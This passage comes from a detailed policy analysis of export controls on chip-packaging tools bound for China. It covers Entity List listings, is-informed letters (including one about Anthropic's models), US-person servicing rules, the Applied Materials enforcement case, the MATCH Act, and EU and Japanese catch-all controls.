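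The Dutch government strongly opposes the act. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", and said his priority was to get the act out of the defence bill. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government thinks the act goes too far and would harm European industry. Much of the concern is about ASML, the Dutch company that dominates advanced lithography, so it is unclear how much the act would change for bonders and grinders.

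Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States must rally its partners to keep critical chip equipment from China. Cooperation would be particularly useful for packaging tools because a Dutch or Japanese control could cover a bonder regardless of which chips it contained. The licensing authority would also be in the same country as the company that built the machine and knows the customer. But the United States would have to persuade its partners to restrict tools that American companies can still sell freely to unlisted packaging houses.

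## Licence duties tied to named buyers, company notices and US staff

An American company can usually sell a bonder to a Chinese packaging house without a licence, because most packaging does not count as production under the rule on advanced chip plants. BIS can stop a particular sale without amending that rule or the item list, either by putting the buyer on the Entity List or by writing to tell the seller that it needs a licence. It also restricts what Americans may do with machines outside US jurisdiction. The back-end exclusion limits some of these powers more than others.

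### Packaging companies on the Entity List

When BIS adds a company to the Entity List, it usually requires a licence to supply that company with anything subject to the EAR, even canteen equipment. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce adds seventy seven parties to export blacklist* (2020) explains that the requirement applies whenever the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate or ultimate recipient, or the end user. It applies regardless of what the company plans to do with the item, so no one has to decide whether packaging counts as production.

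At least one important packaging company, SJ Semiconductor, is in this position. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) listed it alongside the chipmaker SMIC in December 2020. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) describes it as a key player in China's advanced packaging.

The intended use can still affect BIS's decision on a licence application. According to Faegre Drinker's *SMIC 60 more entities added to the Entity List* (2020), the new listings covered EAR99 items, but BIS's presumption of denial for SMIC applied only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. A packaging bonder would probably not meet that description, because plants also use bonders for older chips. If BIS applies the same policy to SJ, an American company would need a licence to sell it a bonder but would have a reasonable chance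 of getting one.

SJ has kept expanding since then. TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that SJ sought 4.8 billion yuan (about $700 million) from a share offering in Shanghai, including roughly 4 billion for a 3D packaging project. It might have grown faster if BIS had not listed it, but the listing did not keep it out of the most advanced kind of packaging. Japanese, Korean or Chinese companies sell many of the tools it needs.

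Its largest competitors do not seem to be on the list. In a notice about the offering, SJ Semiconductor (2026) compared its valuation with those of JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian, whose market values in early April were about 69, 61 and 37 billion yuan. An American company can sell any of them a bonder for ordinary packaging without a licence, unless it has received a letter from BIS or some other control applies. A chip designer could also take its work to one of them if SJ were short of equipment.

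BIS could list these companies too, but a committee of several government departments must approve additions, and the government might not act on its decisions. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the committee had approved listing the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but BIS had not published the listings. Reuters' sources said the administration was trying to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. As of June 2026, the list had not been updated since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Malay Mail (2026).

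Because BIS has not listed CXMT, a US company selling it bonders for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has to work out whether stacking memory changes a chip's technology level.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

An Entity List entry covers the company it names. BIS has traditionally treated a legally separate subsidiary as unlisted, although the listed parent's involvement in a sale still triggers the licence requirement. A listed packaging company could therefore try to buy tools through a subsidiary with a different name.

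BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions on a listed company to any company in which it owns at least 50 per cent. Holdings by different listed companies are added together, so the rule covers a packaging venture if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 25 per cent. An exporter that knows a buyer has a listed owner but cannot determine the size of the stake would have to resolve that warning sign or apply for a licence.

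The rule is not in force because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has extended its suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two governments. As of December 2026, sellers can still treat a separate subsidiary as unlisted, but the rule will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again.

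Even then, a listed company could avoid it by holding only 49 per cent of the buyer, or by having a friendly investor own the buyer instead. BIS therefore needs to list companies by name as well as apply ownership tests, as SJ's case shows. SMIC sold its majority stake in SJ in 2021. If BIS had restricted SJ only as SMIC's affiliate, the sale could have freed it, but SJ also had its own entry, which the sale did not affect.

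### Letters to individual sellers

Paragraph (b) of §744.23 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific export to "a certain end-user". BIS must see an unacceptable risk that the item will be used in, or diverted to, one of the end uses in paragraph (a). BIS gives this power to its Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, who can notify the company orally if a written notice follows within two working days. Exporters call these notices "is-informed" letters.

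A letter to a company imposes a licence duty regardless of what the seller knows about the plant. In April 2026, the Commerce Department sent letters to at least a handful of equipment companies about two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the recipients were believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the leading US toolmakers. US officials believed the plants might make China's most sophisticated chips.

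A toolmaker could hardly have learned this from public information. Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business advertised 28/22-nanometre technology for one plant, Fab 6, and its website did not mention the other plant, which was reportedly under construction. Freifeld's sources said the business was preparing a 7-nanometre process and planned to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. A seller relying on the website might reasonably have concluded that Fab 6 made only older chips and that sales to it needed no licence.

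The Commerce Department had also sent letters in 2022, telling the same three toolmakers to restrict shipments to advanced Chinese plants and writing to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips. Those restrictions later became public rules. BIS created §744.23 only in October 2022, when it issued those rules, so the earlier letters must have relied on other powers. Freifeld notes that restrictions imposed by letter have not always become rules under the Trump administration.

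A letter binds only the company that receives it, which puts that company at a disadvantage to competitors that can keep selling under the ordinary rules. Hua Hong may also be able to replace the American tools with tools from China or other countries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the letters "overdue and welcome" but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

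### Whether a letter can cover packaging

The Hua Hong letters concerned plants that make circuits on wafers, so they do not show that BIS can restrict sales to a packaging house. Paragraph (b) does not mention the back-end exclusion, but it refers to the end uses in paragraph (a), which include the production of chips at an advanced plant. The exclusion narrows "production" in (a)(2), so the narrower meaning also applies to a letter that relies on that end use. BIS could not justify such a letter just by saying that the buyer packages advanced processors.

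BIS could rely on the risk of diversion instead. A packaging house might resell the bonder to an advanced plant for its pilot line, where the exclusion may not apply, or use it to stack memory, which may count as production. BIS needs to find only that the risk is unacceptable, whereas paragraph (a) applies only if the seller knows about the use. A letter might also cite paragraph (a)(4), which the exclusion does not cover, if a Chinese toolmaker seemed likely to obtain the bonder and copy it.

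The supercomputer provisions may be a more direct way to restrict sales of bonders. Paragraph (a)(1) covers the production of components for supercomputers in China, but it doesn't restrict bonder sales on its own because it applies only to certain chips and computers. Paragraph (b), however, covers "any item subject to the EAR" and takes only the end uses from paragraph (a). The text of (a)(1) supports this reading, since it puts the items and the end uses under separate headings.

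An AI processor that will go into a supercomputer is arguably a component of it, and packaging is part of production under the general definition in the EAR. The back-end exclusion does not change that definition for (a)(1). BIS could therefore argue that selling a bonder to a packaging house creates an unacceptable risk that it will be used to produce supercomputer components.

BIS may never have used this interpretation of the text. An exporter could object that BIS was using a clause about supercomputers to get around its own exclusion for packaging. That objection would be weaker if BIS had evidence that the buyer packaged processors for a particular supercomputer than if it pointed only to general demand for AI chips.

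### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The best-known recent letter covered AI models, not chip equipment. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

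The department's is-informed letter cited §744.22(b), which concerns military-intelligence uses and users in countries such as China and Russia, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. It did not use §744.23(b). Neither cited provision depends on the definition of "production" in §744.23, so the back-end exclusion would not limit a similar letter about a bonder. BIS would have to show a risk of military-intelligence use, or treat the bonder's technology as "emerging or foundational" and essential to national security.

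The case shows how quickly the government can act. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on 30 June that the department had removed the restrictions on both models.

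The Fable order is a poor guide to how a court would treat a letter about packaging equipment, because shipping a bonder to Shanghai is plainly an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model may not be one, since a user who sends a prompt and reads the reply does not receive the underlying technology. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, partly on this ground.

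A more relevant weakness is that the department used a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict foreign nationals everywhere, and its letter did not identify the military-intelligence uses it feared. BIS would invite the same criticism if it cited military intelligence to restrict bonders for every Chinese packaging house. A letter about one customer with documented military links would be much easier to defend.

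### Americans who service foreign machines

Letters and Entity List entries do not cover items that are not subject to the EAR. Section 744.6 covers some of what "US persons" do with such items. The term includes US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. A US person generally needs a licence to ship an item for use in chip development or production at an advanced plant in China or another restricted country, to help someone else ship it, or to service it there.

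Most packaging work needs no licence because of the back-end exclusion in §744.6(d)(3). But an American engineer employed by a Chinese service company needs a licence to repair a Japanese etcher at an advanced plant if the engineer knows what the plant makes. Memory-stacking lines and pilot lines raise the same doubts here as they do under §744.23.

If the engineer moves to the Japanese toolmaker, even the etcher repair is usually exempt. BIS exempts individual US persons from the chip controls in §744.6 if they work for a company that is headquartered in the United States or a country in Group A:5 or A:6 and is not majority-owned by companies from restricted countries. The two groups include Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Israel, but not Malaysia. The exemption therefore covers Americans at most of the leading foreign makers of packaging tools. Without it, these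 companies would have a reason to keep their American staff away from Chinese customers or replace them.

The exemption does not cover US companies themselves. But a subsidiary that an American toolmaker has incorporated in Malaysia is not a US person, and its American employees may be exempt if BIS regards them as working for the US parent. If the subsidiary makes a bonder that is not subject to the EAR, the sale may fall outside both §744.6 and any letter issued under §744.23(b). McGuire was worried about this kind of gap.

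Section 744.6 does not fill the gaps left by an Entity List entry either. SJ's entry restricts the items it can receive but does not restrict whom it hires, so an American engineer could probably repair a Japanese bonder there without a licence, provided the work was ordinary packaging and used no parts or technology subject to the EAR.

Under §744.6, BIS can also notify US persons individually that their work could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The exclusion for back-end chip work would not rule out such a notice, but BIS would again need evidence connecting the packaging house to one of those uses.

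### Names, uses and new companies

Licence duties tied to a named company avoid disputes over what counts as packaging, but a buyer may be able to escape them by changing its name. Duties tied to a use still apply after a name change, but for packaging the exclusion applies again.

| | Entity List | Letter under §744.23(b) | US-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end exclusion | Does not apply | Limits letters based on (a)(2) | Applies |
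| Speed | Slow if the government delays publication | Hours or days | In force already |
| Secrecy | Public | Private at first | Public |
| Reach | All sellers of items subject to the EAR | The recipient's sales of items subject to the EAR | US persons' work with items outside the EAR |
| A new shell company | Not covered until BIS lists it, unless a listed company is also a party | May need a new letter | Covered if it runs an advanced plant |

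Secrecy has some advantages for the government. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the government does not publish these letters, uses them fairly regularly for chip equipment going to China, and often follows them with public restrictions. In spring 2026, it sent the Hua Hong letters while holding back more than 100 listings to avoid tension with Beijing. It may have seen letters as less provocative. However, the press reported the Hua Hong letters about a week later, and Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter within four days.

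Secrecy also makes letters less effective against shell companies. A toolmaker that has received a letter about a packaging house may recognise the same managers or delivery address when a new company places an order, but a competitor without a letter would not know to look for them. BIS could write to every likely supplier, but it would have to identify them first, and it could easily miss small distributors.

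For a few important packaging houses, BIS could publish the notice instead of sending individual letters, because paragraph (b) also allows it to inform exporters by amending the EAR. A published notice would bind all sellers of items subject to the EAR. BIS could limit it to bonders and other tools for joining processors to memory, so the packaging house could still buy ordinary supplies. BIS would still have to name the end user, update the notice when a shell company appeared, and find a ground that the back-end exclusion does not remove.

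## How well end-use controls have worked in practice

An end-use control depends on the seller knowing what the buyer will do with a machine, and on the buyer still doing it years later. This can go wrong in at least four ways:

- The seller does not know what the plant makes.
- The buyer lies about what the plant makes or who controls it.
- The buyer tells the truth, then moves the machine or changes its use.
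- Nobody lies, but the plant's status is unclear or about to change, so the sale is lawful.

A toolmaker could have checked Hua Hong's public information carefully and still, out of ignorance, shipped to the company without a licence.

In the best-documented enforcement case in chip equipment, the seller knew who its customer was but misunderstood which of its own machines US law covered, so the case fits none of the four.

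### The shipments to SMIC through South Korea

On 25 September 2020, BIS told the American toolmaker Applied Materials that it needed a licence for certain sales to SMIC, because of the risk that SMIC would divert the goods to military use. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Until then, Applied Materials had built SMIC's ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties, in Massachusetts. It now began building them there and sent them to its South Korean subsidiary for final assembly and testing.

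Applied Materials sent SMIC 54 implanters without a licence between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. It also tried to send two more, one in November 2020 and one in July 2022. The 56 machines were worth about $126 million. BIS classified them under 3B991, which also covers certain die bonders.

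The company's trade staff believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the implanters into foreign products, a test that comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. BIS found that nearly all the parts, including the foreign-made ones, had come from Massachusetts, so the implanters were still American when they left South Korea.

Applied Materials admitted the conduct in a settlement in early 2026. It agreed to a penalty of $252.5 million and two audits of its dealings with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also imposed a three-year export ban, but suspended it as long as the company pays and completes the audits. BIS said the penalty, twice the value of the shipments, was the legal maximum, and that the compliance staff and executives responsible no longer work at the company. The company told Freifeld and Ward that the Justice Department and the Securities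 and Exchange Commission had closed their related investigations.

The case is good evidence of the incentives exporters face. Applied Materials had applied for licences to ship the implanters directly and was still waiting when the first machine left South Korea. The business was worth $112–150 million a year, and one manager wrote that competitors were already "knocking on their door". The company also had a large compliance operation and had applied for more than 1,100 licences over the years. If it could misread a rule about a machine's origin, a small distributor may well struggle with rules about connected buildings and technology levels.

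The case also shows why a duty tied to a named buyer is easier to enforce. SMIC's name was on the shipping documents, so BIS did not have to prove what the implanters were for. To bring a similar case under §744.23, BIS would have to show that the plant made advanced chips and that the seller had "knowledge" of this.

### Lawful sales to companies not yet listed

Much larger sales have gone to China legally. In October 2025, the US House Select Committee on the CCP published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which includes sales data from the five largest toolmakers. It found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. The companies are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and together they have an estimated 80–85 per cent of the market. The committee did not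 look for illegal conduct and does not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

Lam's figures show how quickly a buyer's status can change. In 2024, the company got 7 per cent of its Chinese revenue from customers that were already on one of three US lists of restricted companies. But 59 per cent came from customers that were on a list by February 2025. About half of its Chinese revenue therefore came from companies that the government restricted only later. (Two of the three lists do not themselves require export licences, so some of these sales would have been lawful even afterwards.)

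The committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales to companies taking over the work of those already restricted. Some of the change may have a simpler explanation, since a new plant buys most of its tools while it is being fitted out, often before officials know much about it. In both cases, the tools are delivered before the buyer is restricted.

A related problem is that the lists can include one company but omit another that works closely with it. The memory maker CXMT was on one of the three lists, while Changxin Jidian, which has the same ultimate owner, was on none and bought from all five toolmakers. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the two support each other's work. A seller to Changxin Jidian would have had to work out for itself whether the plant made advanced memory.

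Restrictions on named buyers reduced sales by the companies that had to obey them. Between 2022 and 2024, the American toolmakers' sales to customers already on a list fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million, while the foreign toolmakers' sales to such customers more than tripled as a share of their revenue. In 2024, Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion of equipment and ASML sold them $2.98 billion. Tokyo Electron probably took some of the American companies' business, since it competes directly with them. ASML's sales are weaker evidence of substitution because it mostly does not compete with the American companies.

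A licence requirement also allows exports that BIS approves. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates from 2021 to 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22. Another applied for 66 over nearly the same period, and BIS approved 39 and refused 5. The committee thinks these licences were very likely not for advanced equipment, which would be consistent with BIS's fairly lenient policy for SMIC.

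### Lies and moved machines

There is less evidence of false statements. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes a network of apparently independent plants that Huawei, China's largest chip designer, secretly directs. One of them, PXW, was added to the Entity List in December 2022. SwaySure and PST, which have the same state owner, stayed off the list for another two years and were among the top Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. According to the committee, PXW has facilities close to the network's newer plants.

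The committee drew these conclusions partly from company records and press reports. The conclusions do not show that anyone lied to a toolmaker about end use. A plant can hide its connection to Huawei and still truthfully say that it makes older chips, at least for now.

Diversion is harder still to measure, because the toolmakers' figures record only the first sale. The committee warns that Chinese companies can move "node-agnostic" tools, which work for both old and new kinds of chip, between plants. They can also keep a tool where it is and use it for more advanced chips than regulators expected.

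A commenter gave BIS a similar warning about resale inside China, and BIS's answer relied partly on toolmakers' staff to detect such transfers. Neither the Applied Materials case nor the committee's data shows whether this works. The approach also depends on a seller reporting its own customer, at some cost to itself.

### Checks after delivery

BIS can send an official to check whether a machine is where the buyer said it would be, but in China it needs the government's cooperation. Since October 2022, its policy has been to begin the process of adding a buyer to its Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days. If the delay continues for another 60 days, the policy is to begin the process of adding the buyer to the Entity List. This gives Beijing some reason to let inspectors in.

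An official who visits a plant can establish whether a machine is at the right address, but a visit is much less useful for finding out how the machine has been used. A bonder that joins cheap car chips on the day of the inspection may have been used to stack memory chips the week before, and the official would need the plant's production records to know.

BIS needs capacity for licensing as well as inspection. Of the 196 applications from the first toolmaker, 32 were still pending when the committee reviewed them, although BIS may have been holding some back on purpose. Slow decisions also put pressure on sellers to find another route, as they did at Applied Materials. Investigations are slow too. BIS settled that case with a fine about three and a half years after the last attempted shipment, long after SMIC had received the 54 machines.

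The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended more money for enforcement and analysis at BIS, new computer systems, more flexible hiring and rewards for whistleblowers. It also wanted toolmakers to sell only to final users, notify BIS of exports and build location tracking into their machines. Tracking would help when a tool is moved to another site, but not when it is used for a different purpose at the same site.

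### The argument for controlling the whole country

The committee concluded that controls should apply to all of China instead of to particular companies. Its best evidence comes from Chinese orders for ASML lithography machines. In late 2023, the Dutch government restricted exports of the company's most advanced immersion models to all of China, and Chinese orders for the NXT:2100i and NXT:2050i dropped to zero. The older NXT:1980i needed a US licence only if it was going to certain advanced plants, and Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

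The comparison is useful because the seller is the same and many of the customers probably are too. The committee says the older model can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. But some of the extra orders must have come from plants that make older chips, and some from buyers who would have preferred the newer model. A countrywide control stopped sales of the machines it covered, and buyers turned to the next best model. A list that leaves out close substitutes will therefore achieve less than it seems to.

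The MATCH Act would put pressure on allies and move US law towards countrywide controls. Republican senator Pete Ricketts called the present system a patchwork that Beijing "easily bypasses using front companies" (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, would make the government refuse licences for covered equipment going anywhere in China, except to existing plants that foreign companies own and run. It names etching and deposition tools for through-silicon vias, whatever their performance, and presumes that everything in entries 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 is covered. It does not name bonders, grinders or testers, or the two entries that contain most of them.

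The act could still cover those tools under a general test, which chip equipment meets if agencies determine that China and the other countries of concern do not make it in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. A hybrid bonder might well meet that test, but a moulding press probably would not. The act does not define "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", so a seller could also argue that the term excludes packaging machines.

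Alongside the countrywide controls, the act keeps plant-based ones and makes them much broader. They would apply to any facility in China that makes advanced chips, and to any that Huawei, Hua Hong or certain other companies own or control, or have "ever" owned or controlled. The act appears to include SMIC among those companies by referring to an earlier defence act. SMIC was once the majority owner of SJ Semiconductor, so the controls would probably cover SJ's older packaging plants, whatever work they do. The act also mentions facilities "manufacturing at the direction of" these companies, which could include an outside contractor that buys its own bonder and packages only Huawei's processors.

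The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a new version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), on 22 April and approved it with amendments by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* reports that lawmakers dropped the blanket restrictions on some tools.

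On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the act and other chip measures in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. By then, negotiators had replaced a ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a licence requirement. The act was not yet law on 5 December, and the final version may cover fewer packaging tools than April's.

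A countrywide control would help with some of the failures more than others:

| Failure | Effect of a countrywide control on listed tools |
|---|---|
| The seller does not know what the plant makes | Solves it, because only the destination matters |
| The buyer lies about the plant | Solves it, unless the buyer also hides the destination by ordering through another country |
| The buyer moves the tool or changes its use | Prevents new cases, but does nothing about tools already in China unless it also covers servicing |
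| The plant's status is unclear or about to change | Solves it |
| The seller wrongly thinks that US law does not apply | No help |

### The argument for controlling particular plants

Most chip plants do not make AI processors, but they use many of the same tools as the plants that do. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, and most were low-level items that needed no licence. A countrywide ban on such tools would affect chips for cars and washing machines, while an end-use control can in principle avoid this.

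It would also cost toolmakers a great deal. The three American companies earned $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The House committee thinks they would recover most of this elsewhere. It cites Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said the world would still need the chips, so companies would build the plants in other countries after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". This is a fair point about the industry as a whole, but an American company may not recover its sales if its Chinese customers switch to a Japanese supplier.

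Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has argued that limiting sales will only make Chinese companies build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The committee replies that China already gives toolmaking the highest priority and may be unable to spend more on it usefully. Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the home market from 6 to 14 per cent between 2020 and 2023, but the main US controls arrived partway through that period, so the increase does not show which side is right.

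End-use rules also adapt better to new machines, because they can cover a new kind of press without anyone amending a list. The MATCH Act's general test and annual review are meant to provide the same benefit, but officials would still have to identify each kind of equipment.

This flexibility burdens honest companies. A seller that cannot tell whether a plant is advanced may refuse a lawful order, so an end-use rule can stop some of the ordinary trade it was supposed to spare. Companies raised this kind of concern about the 2022 rule, but BIS's reply still left them responsible for checking every buyer it had not named. Large toolmakers can pay for investigators and lawyers, while smaller ones are more likely to give up the sale or ask few questions.

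US controls as a whole seem to have slowed China's production of advanced processors. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports limited growth in advanced logic capacity since 2020, and cites a US government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Another estimate was 800,000, because of a stockpile of memory. But the countrywide and plant-specific controls operated together, and the most important machines, those for extreme ultraviolet lithography, never went to China. This evidence therefore doesn't justify giving the end-use rules much of the credit.

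### What carries over to packaging tools

All these cases involve front-end equipment, and packaging tools differ from it in ways that mostly make end-use controls harder to enforce.

Packaging tools differ from lithography machines first in number and price. An advanced lithography machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so few are sold and each sale attracts attention. The implanters that reached SMIC were worth about $2.2 million each. Many packaging tools are cheaper still, and a memory plant needs a lot of bonders because each one places dies one at a time or in small groups. BIS would have more sales to watch and less to gain from each case. If the maximum fine is twice the value of the shipment, a seller that ships one $500,000 bonder risks a fine of up to $1 million.

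Packaging tools are also easier to move than the implanters, which travelled as several large modules and had to be installed in SMIC's plants with enclosures from Singapore. A plant could probably move a reflow oven or a moulding press with its own staff. A bonder that aligns contacts a few micrometres apart is more delicate and would need careful recalibration, possibly with the supplier's help. A control on servicing would therefore be useful for advanced bonders but weak for ovens and presses.

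The most serious difference is that packaging tools are "node-agnostic", meaning that the same tool can package both older and advanced chips. A chipmaker usually needs years to develop an advanced process, which gives intelligence agencies some time to notice, as they apparently did at Hua Hong. A packaging house with suitable equipment can start work on AI processors when a customer sends it the dies. It might use the same press for car chips one day and AI processors the next. An end-use statement that was true when the seller shipped the press would soon be out of date, even though nobody had lied or moved the equipment.

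The mistake at Applied Materials is less likely to recur with packaging tools, but the reason does not help the controls. Many leading bonders and grinders are already foreign, so their makers have no need to move production to avoid the ordinary rules.

The evidence favours countrywide controls for a few specialised packaging tools and controls on named buyers for the rest. Via etchers are already partly covered, and hybrid bonders are the obvious next candidate, although makers of camera sensors use them too. Ovens and presses are too common in ordinary packaging for a countrywide ban to make much sense. Listing hybrid bonders alone might not be enough, because manufacturers can also stack memory with thermocompression bonders or mass reflow. Judging by ASML's sales, a Chinese company that could not buy the newest machine would probably order more of the older ones.

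## Catch-all controls in Europe, Asia and the multilateral export-control groups

A Dutch hybrid bonder or a Japanese grinder can usually go to China without a US licence, partly because BIS exempts most exporters in partner countries. Any end-use control on such a sale therefore has to come from the Netherlands or Japan.

Both countries have catch-all controls, as do South Korea, Taiwan and China. Governments designed nearly all of them to stop weapons programmes. One test of how far they extend is a sale to a Chinese company that packages AI processors for commercial data centres and has no known military customers.

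### Weapons programmes and the first catch-alls

In December 1990, the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which aimed to slow the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The initiative combined a list with an end-use control. According to the statement archived by The American Presidency Project, it placed worldwide controls on 50 chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons and required licences for exports that might be related to weapons development.

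A list could not do this alone, because a weapons programme also needs ordinary pumps, valves and computers. The end of the Cold War was another reason for catch-all controls. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *"Catch All" Controls*, an American official explains that the United States had dropped many controls, which helped its companies compete, and had to balance this against the risk of proliferation. The official describes the initiative as "our fancy name for 'catch all' controls". According to the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, the initiative's missile rules covered items that normally needed no licence.

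Other governments also adopted catch-all controls. The EU adopted its first common rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in 1994, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2021). The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their missile-related exports, held a workshop on catch-all controls in 1998 and now requires its members to have them.

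BIS applied the same technique to a commercial product when it wrote §744.23 in 2022. Earlier US end-use controls had covered weapons of mass destruction and, since 2007, military end uses in China. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls §744.23 a major policy change, but slightly overstates the change by saying the earlier controls were limited to weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, BIS still justified its limits on US persons by telling them that helping China make advanced chips "could involve" support for such weapons.

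### The European Union

The EU's catch-all is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*. It covers unlisted dual-use goods for three kinds of use:

- Work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them, in any country outside the EU.
- A military end use in a country under an arms embargo.
- Parts for military goods that someone has exported from an EU country illegally.

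An exporter needs a licence if its national authority tells it that the goods "are or may be intended" for one of these uses. If the exporter already knows that they are, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. (Under §744.23, by contrast, the exporter's knowledge creates the licence requirement directly.) Member states can also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

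The military provision covers production and test equipment, which could include a bonder, but only if the equipment is for developing, making or maintaining items on a member state's military list. A processor designed for a missile would probably be on such a list, but a commercial AI processor would not be, even if the Chinese army bought some.

It is also doubtful whether China counts as a country under an arms embargo. European leaders announced an embargo in a political declaration in 1989, but the regulation counts only embargoes based on a decision or common position of the EU Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. On a literal reading, a Dutch company could knowingly send a bonder to a Chinese missile factory and still fall outside the military provision, although the missile provision might apply.

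The Dutch company in the example therefore does not need a licence under Article 4. The authorities could try to connect the plant to nuclear weapons, for example by showing that its processors were going into a computer that simulates warheads. The words "for use in connection with" might be broad enough to cover this, but the authorities would need evidence about that particular plant.

Article 9 is more promising. It lets a member state restrict unlisted dual-use goods for reasons of public security or human rights, with no need for a link to weapons. The Netherlands relied on it in June 2023 when it began to require licences for more types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch measure was a list, but the article does not seem to require one. It sets out what member states must report "if the measure is the establishment of a national control list", which implies that a measure could take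 another form. A government could probably use Article 9 to require a licence for any tool bound for a plant that packages AI processors.

Article 10 lets other member states use such a list. If the Netherlands listed hybrid bonders, Austria could require an Austrian company to get a licence to export them by telling the company that the machines may be intended for a use that threatens public security. This combines a list with an end-use control, and Austria would not need its own list.

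The EU has already added one catch-all trigger that does not depend on weapons, which is a precedent for writing a new purpose into EU law. Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance goods that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. It would not cover chip-packaging equipment, because the goods must be specially designed for covert surveillance. In March 2025, CSIS described Article 5 as untested.

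The EU also has a weaker version of the US-person rule. Article 8 controls technical assistance, including repair and maintenance, but only when the goods are listed and intended for the weapons-related uses in Article 4. Member states may extend it to unlisted goods. A Dutch engineer can therefore service an unlisted bonder in Shanghai without authorisation unless the Netherlands extends the control and finds a military link.

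### Japan's 2025 revision

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) changed its catch-all controls in October 2025. METI's *Update on Japan’s Export Controls* (2025) explains that Russian weapons used in Ukraine contained Japanese products, including electronic components, and that Russia had used Japanese machine tools to make weapons.

Japanese exporters already had to check whether unlisted goods might be used for weapons of mass destruction. For conventional weapons, a company selling to China needed a licence only if METI told it to get one. It now also has to make its own checks, but only for certain "specific items". According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), the new duty applies to what METI calls general countries, which include China. For countries under a UN arms embargo, the checks cover nearly all goods.

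METI defined the specific items by customs code. METI's *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025), a set of slides on the revision, gives the codes for machine tools, integrated circuits, radar, drones, navigation equipment and some test instruments. It leaves out heading 8486 (chipmaking machines) and 9030.82 (chip-testing instruments). One company asked METI whether a robot built into a chipmaking machine would count as a specific item. METI replied that exporters do not need to check the use or user of goods whose codes it has not named, and that this includes parts.

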